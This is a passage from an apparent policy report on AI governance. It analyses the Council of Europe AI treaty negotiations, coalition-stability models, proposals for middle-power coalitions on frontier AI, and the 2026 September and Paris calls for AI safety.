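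But payments can encourage other states to hold back. If the coalition pays Elm for being reluctant, a neighbour that would have joined without payment has a reason to seem reluctant too. The coalition can limit this by publishing its terms in advance, such as help for every member below a certain income, and by closing the offer on a fixed date.

Whether the donor can withdraw the benefits it provides also matters. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke South Korea's waivers, and Seoul had to look for other protection. A recipient should therefore prefer benefits that last, such as trained inspectors. The donor will want to provide them in stages, so that it can stop if the recipient doesn't comply.

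Britain is already offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could make a testing rule cheaper for a state like Elm. India may want something harder to provide. In The Indian Express column, a defence and technology adviser urges it to join any open framework but to accept oversight only in return for "equitable access to compute and models". The September signatories would struggle to provide this because they hold so little of the world's AI computing power. They can't protect Britain's access to American models either. They could pay for Elm's testing office themselves, but they would probably need help from Washington or Beijing to satisfy India or reassure Britain.

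## The Council of Europe's AI treaty as a test case

European governments have tried once to bring the United States into a binding AI agreement by softening its terms. The result was the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it.

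The treaty concerns human rights and does not limit frontier development. It requires members to keep AI from undermining privacy, equality and elections, give people a way to complain, and require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Council of Europe, 2024). No article caps computing power or provides for inspectors. The treaty excludes national defence entirely and mostly excludes research until someone can use the resulting system.

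The treaty is an easier case than an agreement on frontier AI because its rule placed little burden on states, and most of the states negotiating it were on good terms. China, India and Russia took no part. The talks can't show how rivals would bargain over a burdensome limit, but researchers can use them to compare what governments asked for with what their own laws already required.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gives the fullest account of the bargaining, based on seven interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees included one government negotiator, one European Commission official and two members of the negotiating committee's bureau. They were recalling events from one to three years earlier, and some had an interest in presenting their own side favourably, so they are more reliable on what was agreed than on why.

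### The Commission slows the talks

The committee that drafted the treaty first met in April 2022. Every member of the Council of Europe could vote, while eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as non-voting observers. Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission nevertheless dominated the talks.

In August 2022 the Commission, which was not ready to begin negotiating, asked EU governments for authority to do so on their behalf, arguing that only the EU could conclude a treaty that affected its common rules. The request, available through EU Monitor, lists meetings planned for that September and November. According to Global Partners Digital (2022), a human rights organisation, the Commission's stance effectively barred EU members from negotiating individually in the meantime, and the November meeting moved to 2023. EU governments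 granted the mandate on 21 November 2022. Serious bargaining began the following spring, about a year after the committee's first meeting.

Campaigners objected. Global Partners Digital warned that people outside the EU, whom the AI Act would not protect, might have to wait longer for any binding rules. A joint statement to the EU, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, said that "there is no pause button for the deployment of AI systems".

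On Börzel's account, the EU should have pushed ahead, since it was preparing the strictest AI law and had plenty of officials to argue for it. It did push later, but in 2022 the AI Act was still a draft, which Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) called "a moving target". The EU also expected to carry out the treaty through the Act, as *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* explains on Futurium, the Commission's own platform. If the treaty had come first, it might have required things the Act did not contain, and EU legislators would have had to reopen their compromises. By waiting, the Commission made its own law the starting point for the treaty.

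Adaptation cost therefore explains the delay only if we count a law the EU was still writing. Börzel's scheme assigns a state one strategy for each rule, but the Commission used two. It delayed first so that it could push ahead more effectively later.

The Commission was also sincere about waiting for a mandate. It had requested the mandate itself, received it within about three months and then returned to the negotiations. However, officials told Hoxtell that the mandate was not the only reason for the wait, and that progress on the AI Act also mattered.

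### Wide membership or strict terms

Negotiators then had to choose between a strict treaty that few states would join and a looser one that might attract many. The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France, Spain and Ireland, preferred wide membership. So did the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

The EU states would have had to adapt little to either a strict or a loose treaty. Companies and public bodies in the EU would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty contained, and complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. Adaptation cost correctly predicts that these governments would accept a strict text, but not that they would settle for a loose one. The EU gave up much of its chance to bind foreign competitors in return for a treaty with more members.

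Loosening a treaty's terms to attract more members can be worthwhile. Suppose strict terms would prevent half of the harm from AI in each member state, and loose terms a tenth. The loose treaty would then prevent more harm only if its members faced more than five times as much harm in total as the strict treaty's members. A few large countries could make up that difference, which is why European negotiators cared so much about the American signature.

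Civil society groups opposed the trade. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that a treaty without enforceable rights would amount to a declaration of principles. They wanted independent oversight, outright bans on some uses of AI, and international human rights law to take precedence over national discretion. They got little on bans, since each member only has to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights. They did better on impact assessments, which the treaty makes compulsory.

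The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, replied that a treaty had to be binding but flexible enough for states to fit it into their own legal systems. Hoxtell adds that the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention is still in use after more than two decades because its drafters relied on principles instead of naming particular technologies.

Schneider's reply defends the treaty's durability well, but a treaty can last a long time and still have little effect. The drafters deliberately limited how much governments would have to change. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. Members must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government whose existing laws are good enough can comply without passing new ones. Administrative guidance can also count as a measure.

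### Whether to cover private companies

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default but let each state opt out. The United States wanted companies left out unless a state opted in, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this version. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, the Commission had offered the opt-out to meet American concerns, but the two sides still could not agree.

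Both positions matched domestic law. The AI Act placed duties on companies as well as public bodies, so the European version required nothing new of EU members. The United States had no general AI statute, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The administration could set terms for contractors but could not regulate other companies without Congress. American negotiators accepted rules for government use of AI and for companies working on a government's behalf, which covered almost exactly what the administration already had authority to regulate.

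Adaptation cost predicts that Washington would resist binding duties on companies, but it does not explain why Washington refused the opt-out, which would also have let it leave American companies alone. Hoxtell argues that an opt-out would have required the United States to exempt its companies openly from a human rights treaty. Neither Börzel nor Sprinz and Vaahtoranta include the resulting damage to reputation in their schemes. Adding it would make both schemes fit this case better but harder to test.

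Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won, though the final wording is slightly stricter than a pure opt-in. Every member must address the risks from private companies' AI and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main duties to companies or by "other appropriate measures". The Commission had fought for the declaration. But the explanatory report allows those other measures to be voluntary, so a government could meet the obligation largely by encouraging companies to regulate themselves.

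The drop in companies' attendance is good evidence that the treaty would cost them little, because a business that feared large losses would have kept coming. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that sent representatives, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and companies in the EU already faced the AI Act.

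Critics thought the companies' lack of concern was the problem. Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that most of the risks come from how the private sector designs and uses AI. AlgorithmWatch feared the treaty would be mainly symbolic. Negotiators answered that the opt-in would attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies.

This answer has a serious weakness. American membership was valuable largely because American companies build most of the leading AI systems, yet the terms that brought the United States in allowed it to place almost no obligations on those companies. That left government use of AI, in areas such as policing, welfare and border control. Government use is important for human rights, but it would matter much less in an agreement about frontier development, which is mostly done by private companies.

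### Who wanted national security covered

The two sides reversed roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, and the EU insisted on excluding them.

The Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. Because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to its members, EU governments demanded a wider exemption, and they got it. They also never authorised the Commission to include national security in the Council of Europe talks. The Commission's position therefore followed EU law closely, as the adaptation cost explanation predicts.

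The American position is much harder to explain by what the country stood to lose. With its large intelligence services and the most advanced AI, the United States had more to lose than anyone else from rules on security uses. American officials wanted such rules anyway, arguing that a government such as China's would be unable to join the treaty without accepting limits on its security services, and that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The Biden administration saw the treaty partly as a tool in its contest with China.

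Under the final text, the clause was hardly necessary to exclude China. A state that did not help draft the treaty can join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing member, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state. Any one member could therefore keep China out. The United States would have that veto only if it ratified the treaty.

US officials may also have believed that their agencies already met the proposed standard, in which case covering them would have required little change. Or they may have seen that the EU could not agree, so making the demand carried little risk. The interviews don't directly support either explanation.

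Legal authority explains both disputes better than cost does. A US president can direct intelligence agencies but generally needs Congress to regulate companies. The Commission can propose rules for the European market but has no power over member states' security services. As in Putnam's two-level game, each side asked for obligations it could deliver at home and resisted those it could not. This doesn't fully explain the American position, because it doesn't show why the United States wanted the obligations it could deliver.

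The United States gave way. Members need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Civil society groups had pressed for that last condition but still warned that the exemption could become a general excuse. The explanatory report is meant to limit the exemption by keeping ordinary police work within the treaty unless national security is at stake, along with the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But the treaty creates no court or inspectorate to check whether a member has applied the exemption too broadly.

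### What the American signature cost

The Commission's main concession was to give up the default coverage of companies. It had earlier argued that a treaty without this coverage would be too limited to deal with the risks.

The negotiations also became less open. The Commission at first wanted to let civil society groups into the drafting sessions, but some EU governments, like the United States and the United Kingdom, wanted the sessions closed, and the Commission gave way. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *CAIDP statement on AI Committee draft recommendation* blames states outside the Council of Europe for the decision, though Hoxtell's evidence suggests that some EU governments were also responsible. Officials defended closed sessions by saying that negotiating positions had been leaking and time was short. The 68 representatives of civil society and industry could still speak in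 plenary meetings, but they had little time to study the drafts. A government negotiator told Hoxtell that their arguments had nonetheless changed both the treaty and the explanatory report. The wording on impact assessments and national security supports this, though neither change reversed a decision that governments cared about.

Countries other than the United States were also responsible for some of the treaty's weak clauses. European governments wanted wide membership for their own reasons, and they demanded the security exemption. Officials from most countries resisted strict rules on research because they feared discouraging innovation.

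The concession largely explains why the United States, which rejects binding rules on its companies, signed a binding treaty. By September 2024 the text required little more of the United States than its own policy on federal agencies did. As with Alder, one version of the rule would have been a heavy burden on the United States and another a light one. A Biden administration official said at the time that the country was "committed to ensuring that AI technologies support respect for human rights", according to Proto Thema, citing the Financial Times. Signing also let the United States shape a text that other governments might copy.

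President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order. The treaty's text had not changed, but the United States would now have to adapt more to comply, because it would need to restore safeguards it had removed. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump.

Without ratification, the signature has little legal effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratifying. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has also never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

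The signature may have mattered more politically, by persuading others to sign. Ten of the treaty's 21 signatories joined after Trump took office in January 2025, including Canada and Japan only three weeks later. American disengagement evidently did not deter them. But Canada and Japan had both backed the American version of the clause on companies, so the concession may have persuaded them to sign even though it failed to secure the United States' commitment.

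Europe made its concession when it agreed the text, while the United States could put off its own commitment indefinitely, much as it did after shaping the Kyoto Protocol. The concession will be difficult to remove because, once the treaty is in force, an amendment needs every member's agreement, and a single government could block any change to the choice on companies. Negotiators could have protected themselves by making that choice expire if the states that had asked for it did not ratify within a few years. The United States might then have refused to sign, but Europe would have been little worse off than it is now.

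The damage inside Europe is small because states can choose the stricter option. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU and Norway have declared they will apply the treaty's main duties to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States made no declaration when it signed and does not have to make one until it ratifies.

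### Signatures without ratifications

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Albania became the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026 the Dutch database still showed only one ratification, so the treaty was not in force.

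To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

The EU's insistence on acting as a single party has made the threshold harder to reach. Its 27 countries all belong to the Council of Europe, and the AI Act has already prepared them to comply, but none has signed separately and together they supply one ratification. MLex's *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* reports that the Commission and EU governments had argued over who was entitled to sign. Unless an EU country joins in its own right, the three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members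 that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding agreement but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign. Ratifying adds parliamentary work and, once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties that will interpret it and monitor what members do. Some governments may not want that scrutiny while their competitors avoid it. Signing and then waiting is a form of holding back, and it benefits governments as long as signing brings most of the credit.

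For small states, a lack of capacity is a more likely obstacle than reluctance. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom the treaty gives states to adapt measures to their own institutions, according to the news site Meta.mk. Officials still had to analyse the treaty and align national law with it before ratifying. A state that joins must also have an independent oversight body with enough expertise and money, and must report on its progress within two years. The Council of Europe has tried to reduce this burden with a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. It ran a training session in June 2025 for about 100 participants from 30 countries.

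Governments that wait also risk losing a say in the conference's rules of procedure, which will determine how much each government has to disclose. The first members will write these rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, and Hoxtell thinks that some states may ratify to help shape them. A government that dislikes the outcome can leave on little more than three months' notice, so fear of being trapped is a weak reason to stay out. By late October 2026, the prospect of early influence and the ease of leaving had persuaded only one signatory to ratify, the EU, which had the least to change.

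## Coalitions without the United States and China

European governments softened their AI treaty to win an American signature, and two years later the United States still has not ratified it. They could have written a stricter treaty without the United States, with whichever countries were willing. But members of such a coalition may leave, and even if they all stay, the companies that build frontier AI may carry on as before.

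### Why small groups hold together

Nobody can force a government to join an agreement or stay in one, so an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping it to leaving, given how the others would respond. Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

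Suppose 20 identical states could each restrain their AI development. A state that does so loses 10 points, and every state gains 3 points of safety, including the states that do nothing. (These points are separate from the ones used for Alder and Birch.) No state would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 10 points and gain only 3. The members of a coalition decide together, and they restrain themselves only if that leaves them better off as a group.

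| Members | Do they restrain? | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, since 9 is less than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 15 − 10 = 5 | 12 |
| 20 | Yes | 60 − 10 = 50 | 57 |

If one member leaves a group of four, the other three stop restraining themselves and the leaver loses its 2 points. If a member leaves a group of five, the other four continue restraining themselves. The leaver saves 10 points and loses only the 3 that its own restraint produced, so it is 7 points better off. The same is true in any larger group. Outsiders have no reason to join the group of four, since they already get 12 points without restraining themselves and would get 5 as members.

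The group therefore stays at four. The 20 states gain 200 points between them, compared with 1,000 if all of them took part.

The stable group shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable, so large groups form when there is little to gain from cooperating. If each state's restraint gave everyone 6 points instead of 3, two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable group would shrink to two. It would achieve a tenth of the possible gain instead of a fifth. If each state's restraint gave everyone 1 point, the stable group would have 11 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 200 points in total.

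More elaborate models give similar numbers. According to the review by Grabisch and colleagues, the founding papers of the 1990s found that typically two or three identical countries would join an environmental agreement, and a later paper found that at most four would join in a common version of the model, however many countries there were.

The result depends on what a departing member expects the others to do. Some economists assume that one departure would destroy the agreement. All 20 states would then stay, because a state that left would get nothing instead of 50 points. But the threat of collapse is hard to believe, since the remaining 19 would still get 47 points each by carrying on.

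A charge for leaving can also hold a larger group together, as Grabisch and colleagues find. In the example, a charge of more than 7 points would keep every member in. But it wouldn't attract new members, and it might deter a cautious government from signing. A penalty on outsiders deals with both problems. If the members' trade measures took 8 points from every non-member, an outsider facing the group of four would get 4 points by staying out and 5 by joining. The last of the 20 to join would get 49 points outside and 50 inside. The example leaves out the members' own losses from the trade measures, which could be large.

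### When the biggest players are missing

Real states differ, and their differences can make a coalition more effective. In *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, Singer and Musacchio (2010) simulated an agreement among 12 spacefaring nations to bring down their old satellites before they became debris. Members that did less than their share paid those that did more. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable, and the best achieved 46% of the clean-up that full cooperation would.

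That coalition contained the three largest launchers, which accounted for 64% of all launches, and the three smallest. In the model, the nations with the most satellites also benefited most from a clean orbit, so the biggest polluters had the most to gain. Some of the model's figures for costs and damage were illustrative. A coalition of middle powers on frontier AI would lack the equivalent of those large launchers. Another paper in the review by Grabisch and colleagues, which is closer to the middle powers' position, found that large coalitions of unequal countries form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good, so membership grows but pollution hardly falls.

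Even if Birch, Cedar and Elm all adopted the cap on training, Alder would go on training. In the example with 20 states, suppose that only two build frontier AI and that restraint by each of the other 18 gives everyone 0.1 points of safety instead of 3. Restraint by all 18 would then give everyone 1.8 points, less than restraint by one leading state. An agreement among the 18 would achieve almost nothing, though it might be perfectly stable because states with no frontier companies lose little by keeping it.

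At a meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. By contrast, the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser wanted a coalition so that Canada would have something to bargain with. The article quotes the adviser without a name, as the meeting's rules required.

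### What middle powers have to bargain with

Chip-making inputs probably give other states their strongest leverage, because the leading states can't quickly replace them. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and South Korean factories make most of the world's memory chips. But withholding these inputs would take effect slowly, because the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, which hold at least four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, would keep working. It would also be risky, because ASML's machines contain American parts, and the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, which relies on the United States for protection against China. For now the Netherlands, as a member of Pax Silica, is helping to secure the supply of chips.

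Market access is easier to use, since the EU already has the law and the power to fine. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch would rather see governments use these powers than draft a treaty. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end their irresponsible conduct. His plan depends partly on Washington, because he also wants the US government to enforce its laws against hacking. European enforcement would not reach models that companies keep for themselves. Companies can also threaten to withhold their models from a country, which Britain's business secretary has said he fears. Countries with smaller markets would have more reason to fear this.

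A government can set conditions for the data centres on its territory, since their owners need permits and electricity. After public opposition to new data centres in Canada, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced an agreement with leading AI companies. They are to limit noise and environmental damage and work with communities on electricity and water, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The agreement is voluntary and does not cover what the companies train in the data centres. Companies will therefore talk to a host government, but there is no sign that they would accept a limit on training in return for a site. Even together, the middle powers host too little of the world's computing power for a refusal to harm companies much, and a company that is refused a site can usually build in another country.

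Governments have cooperated most on joint testing, which is inexpensive. Australia and Canada have agreed that their AI safety institutes will exchange methods and evaluations and do research together, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The British and Norwegian governments intend to share testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, including through their cyber security agencies (Cabinet Office). None of these institutes can test a model properly unless its developer cooperates, so testing alone exerts little pressure. It is more useful when governments also control access to their markets, because a regulator that wants to refuse a dangerous model has to be able to show that it is dangerous.

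One participant in Ottawa suggested that middle powers also have allies inside the companies. After a trip to California, they reported that some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were very worried about the speed of development and wanted middle powers to step in. The account is anonymous and second-hand, and these employees may not decide what their companies do.

### Deterring superintelligence jointly

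In 2025 a group of researchers proposed that middle powers use almost all of this leverage at once, in a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They argue that a country that automated every important part of AI research would keep pulling ahead until nobody could resist it. Middle powers can't win such a race. The researchers think most of them would do better to stop it than to side with a leading state and hope for good treatment afterwards.

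Members would submit to a common verification system and press other countries to join. They would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. A country that went ahead with dangerous research would face tighter export controls, then sanctions, then embargoes, and then complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

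The agreement would set the penalty for crossing each red line in advance, and all members would impose it together. Outsiders would then know what to expect, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole coalition.

Much of this follows the logic of the 20 states. The trade measures penalize outsiders, so joining becomes more attractive as the group grows. If either the United States or China eventually joined, the other would face the rest of the world alone. The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so early signatories would not have to confront either country by themselves.

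The population requirement is hard to meet. The 20 states that signed the September 2026 call have very roughly 15% of the world's GDP but only about 6% of its people. Adding the rest of the EU would raise the GDP share to about a quarter, but the population share would still be less than a tenth. India has almost 18% of the world's population. Without it, the coalition would need several countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Most countries like these have asked for more access to AI, not for embargoes on its suppliers.

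The military part is the least convincing. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run counts as one. Few middle powers have nuclear weapons, while both leading states do, and many of the most likely members rely on American troops for their defence.

Critics of the proposal raised two further objections online. One was that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive superiority if they believed that superintelligence was two to five years away. One of the researchers answered that this is why the plan goes beyond trade measures, and that even a failed embargo could slow the leading states while middle powers prepared a stronger military deterrent. The answer is consistent, but it means that the coalition's success would depend on military deterrence, the weakest part of the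 plan, when the danger was greatest.

The other objection is that the coalition would share the burden of retaliation, while the United States, or China by its own methods, would deal with members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early. In the worked example, each member of the stable group of four gains only 2 points, so an outside power could get one to leave by offering slightly more than that. The other three would then stop restraining themselves.

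The United States has the means to do this, as its revocable waivers for South Korea's chipmakers showed. According to ECFR, it also used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

The researcher conceded that the first version of the plan did not address this objection, and suggested that very heavy penalties for leaving might help, but that governments would ultimately have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A country would be hard to tempt away if its leaders thought that even in the best outcome of superintelligence, their own state would disappear under American domination.

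Penalties would make it more expensive to buy off a member, but the states imposing them would be under the same pressure. The reply therefore works only if, in the terms used for Birch and Alder, a government sees its exposure as so great that no realistic side payment could make up for it. Governments could come to believe this, and it would solve most of the coalition's problems. But no middle power has acted as if it believed this, and the governments most worried about frontier AI have so far asked for tests and standards.

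### A club that builds AI

ECFR proposes a club with almost the opposite purpose, in which middle powers would pool their resources to build advanced AI so that they no longer depended on American or Chinese companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power alone can match either leading state, but that together they can keep some technological independence.

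Members would start with joint research, especially on methods that the leading companies have neglected and that might need less money. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative backed by 30 leading researchers, and ECFR hopes that other countries will set up similar programmes and link them. Members would also share computing power. The EU would open its planned "AI gigafactories" to partners in return for money and access to the partners' own machines. Finally, the club would offer its technology to poorer countries, which could then bargain harder with American and Chinese suppliers.

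A club that reserves its computing power and models for members should be easier to hold together than an agreement on restraint, because a country that leaves loses access to them. A country that free-rides on an agreement on restraint loses little, since it still benefits from the safety that others' restraint brings.

A coalition without the United States and China would struggle to match their scale. ECFR counts 73 cutting-edge models from those two countries in 2024 and 13 from everyone else. The EU's €20 billion would build facilities for up to 100,000 advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips in China were already equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, although newer chips do more work than an H100. ECFR's plan relies partly on a research breakthrough that would make frontier AI cheaper, and nobody can count on one. ECFR accepts that even with a breakthrough, the club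 would need a great deal of computing power.

Governments have so far promised each other little. Canada and Norway issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) after their ministers met in February, and Britain and Norway agreed in November to "explore" cooperation on computing infrastructure. Governments are spending larger sums at home. Canada, for example, is investing $1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to Global News.

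If the club did reach the frontier, its members' restraint would start to matter, and they could offer it to Washington and Beijing in exchange for similar restraint. But they would also have companies with a lot to lose. Birch supports the cap on training because it has no frontier industry. If it had a share in one, it might hesitate as Cedar does. The club would also add a third competitor to a race that, according to the deterrence proposal, nobody should be running.

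The two ideas could still be combined if the club admitted only countries that adopt a common testing rule. Researchers who study environmental treaties have long suggested linking an agreement to benefits that only members receive. ECFR would leave governance until later, which makes the club easier to start, but a rule is harder to add once countries already have the benefits.

### The September call

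The largest group of governments to ask for control of frontier AI in 2026 used none of these levers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their statement on 21 September at the UN in New York. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names under it. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 states:

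- In Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova and Türkiye
- Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa

Press reports give other totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports 21 countries and the Commission, while DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports 22 countries. Counting Finland twice would produce the first figure, and counting every name as a country would produce the second.

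The statement makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

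Hindustan Times points out that the statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. It also doesn't include a call for a slowdown, although The Straits Times reports that several heads of AI companies had called for one earlier that month. The wording on mandatory tests is odd, because a test is mandatory only if somebody has the power to require it, but the signatories address their request to companies and don't promise to pass a law.

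Stubb hoped to attract the two leading states and said that safeguards would be in the interest of both. DCNews, relaying an interview with Politico, reports that the Finns would prefer a body within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb was willing to consider other forms so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre wanted the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency to take up the subject because those groups are smaller and more focused. Both men were keeping open the possibility that the United States would join, which helps explain why the text contains no threats.

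Some of the signatories have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act. Japan, South Korea, France, Italy and Poland did not sign. Neither did Britain and India, for the reasons discussed in the section on holding back. A coalition that wanted to restrict chip-making inputs would need at least Japan and South Korea to join.

It isn't clear who would lead such a coalition. Carney had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to its domestic legislation, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). He claimed a "very leading" role only for the $150 million that Canada is putting into Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

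### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed in September.

The Call's main novelty was that companies signed it too. Citing the Canadian prime minister's office, NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups also signed. Middle powers thus got promises from American developers without needing the American government's consent.

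Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but weren't among the first signatories. Global News includes Japan among them, but the Canadian list doesn't. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risks and said that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, which suggests that the US government was at least willing to listen. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* notes that the French list of participants included no EU officials, although the EU has more power over companies than any government that signed.

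ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Governments, developers and researchers are to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. The evaluations will cover cyber attacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.

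Developers promised to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their systems, give qualified independent experts access, and have a way to shut the systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

These promises are more specific than the September requests, and the people who made them can carry them out. A shared format for results would be useful even to governments that never signed. But the Call is voluntary, and none of the promises limits what anyone may build. Libnanews reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that nothing was wrong with the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before.

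The Call remains open to new signatories. Coalition theory predicts quick growth when membership requires little, so a longer list of signatories would not show that the governments on it would accept a demanding rule. The missing companies may matter more than the missing countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed. Unless Google signs, the public repository will depend on other arrangements for any results on Gemini, one of the most capable models in the world.

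## The United States and China as coalition partners

A coalition of middle powers can test models and share reports, but a cap on training does little while the United States and China stay out, and bringing in only one of them would not be enough. A columnist in The Indian Express points out that companies across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese models that anyone can download. He expects a regime without China to become a Western club facing a rival set of Chinese standards.

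### When a leader would join

Unlike other states, a leading state may refuse an AI agreement because it expects to win the race that the agreement would stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is mainly about a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and prove to outsiders what the chip had computed. An appendix uses a simple model of the leading state's choice to examine when two rival powers would accept limits that such processors could help check.

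A state that stays out of the agreement races. It may win or lose, or the race may end in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or AI that nobody can control. The agreement preserves the current balance of power and is worth 1 to each state, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, a state joins if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < *A*

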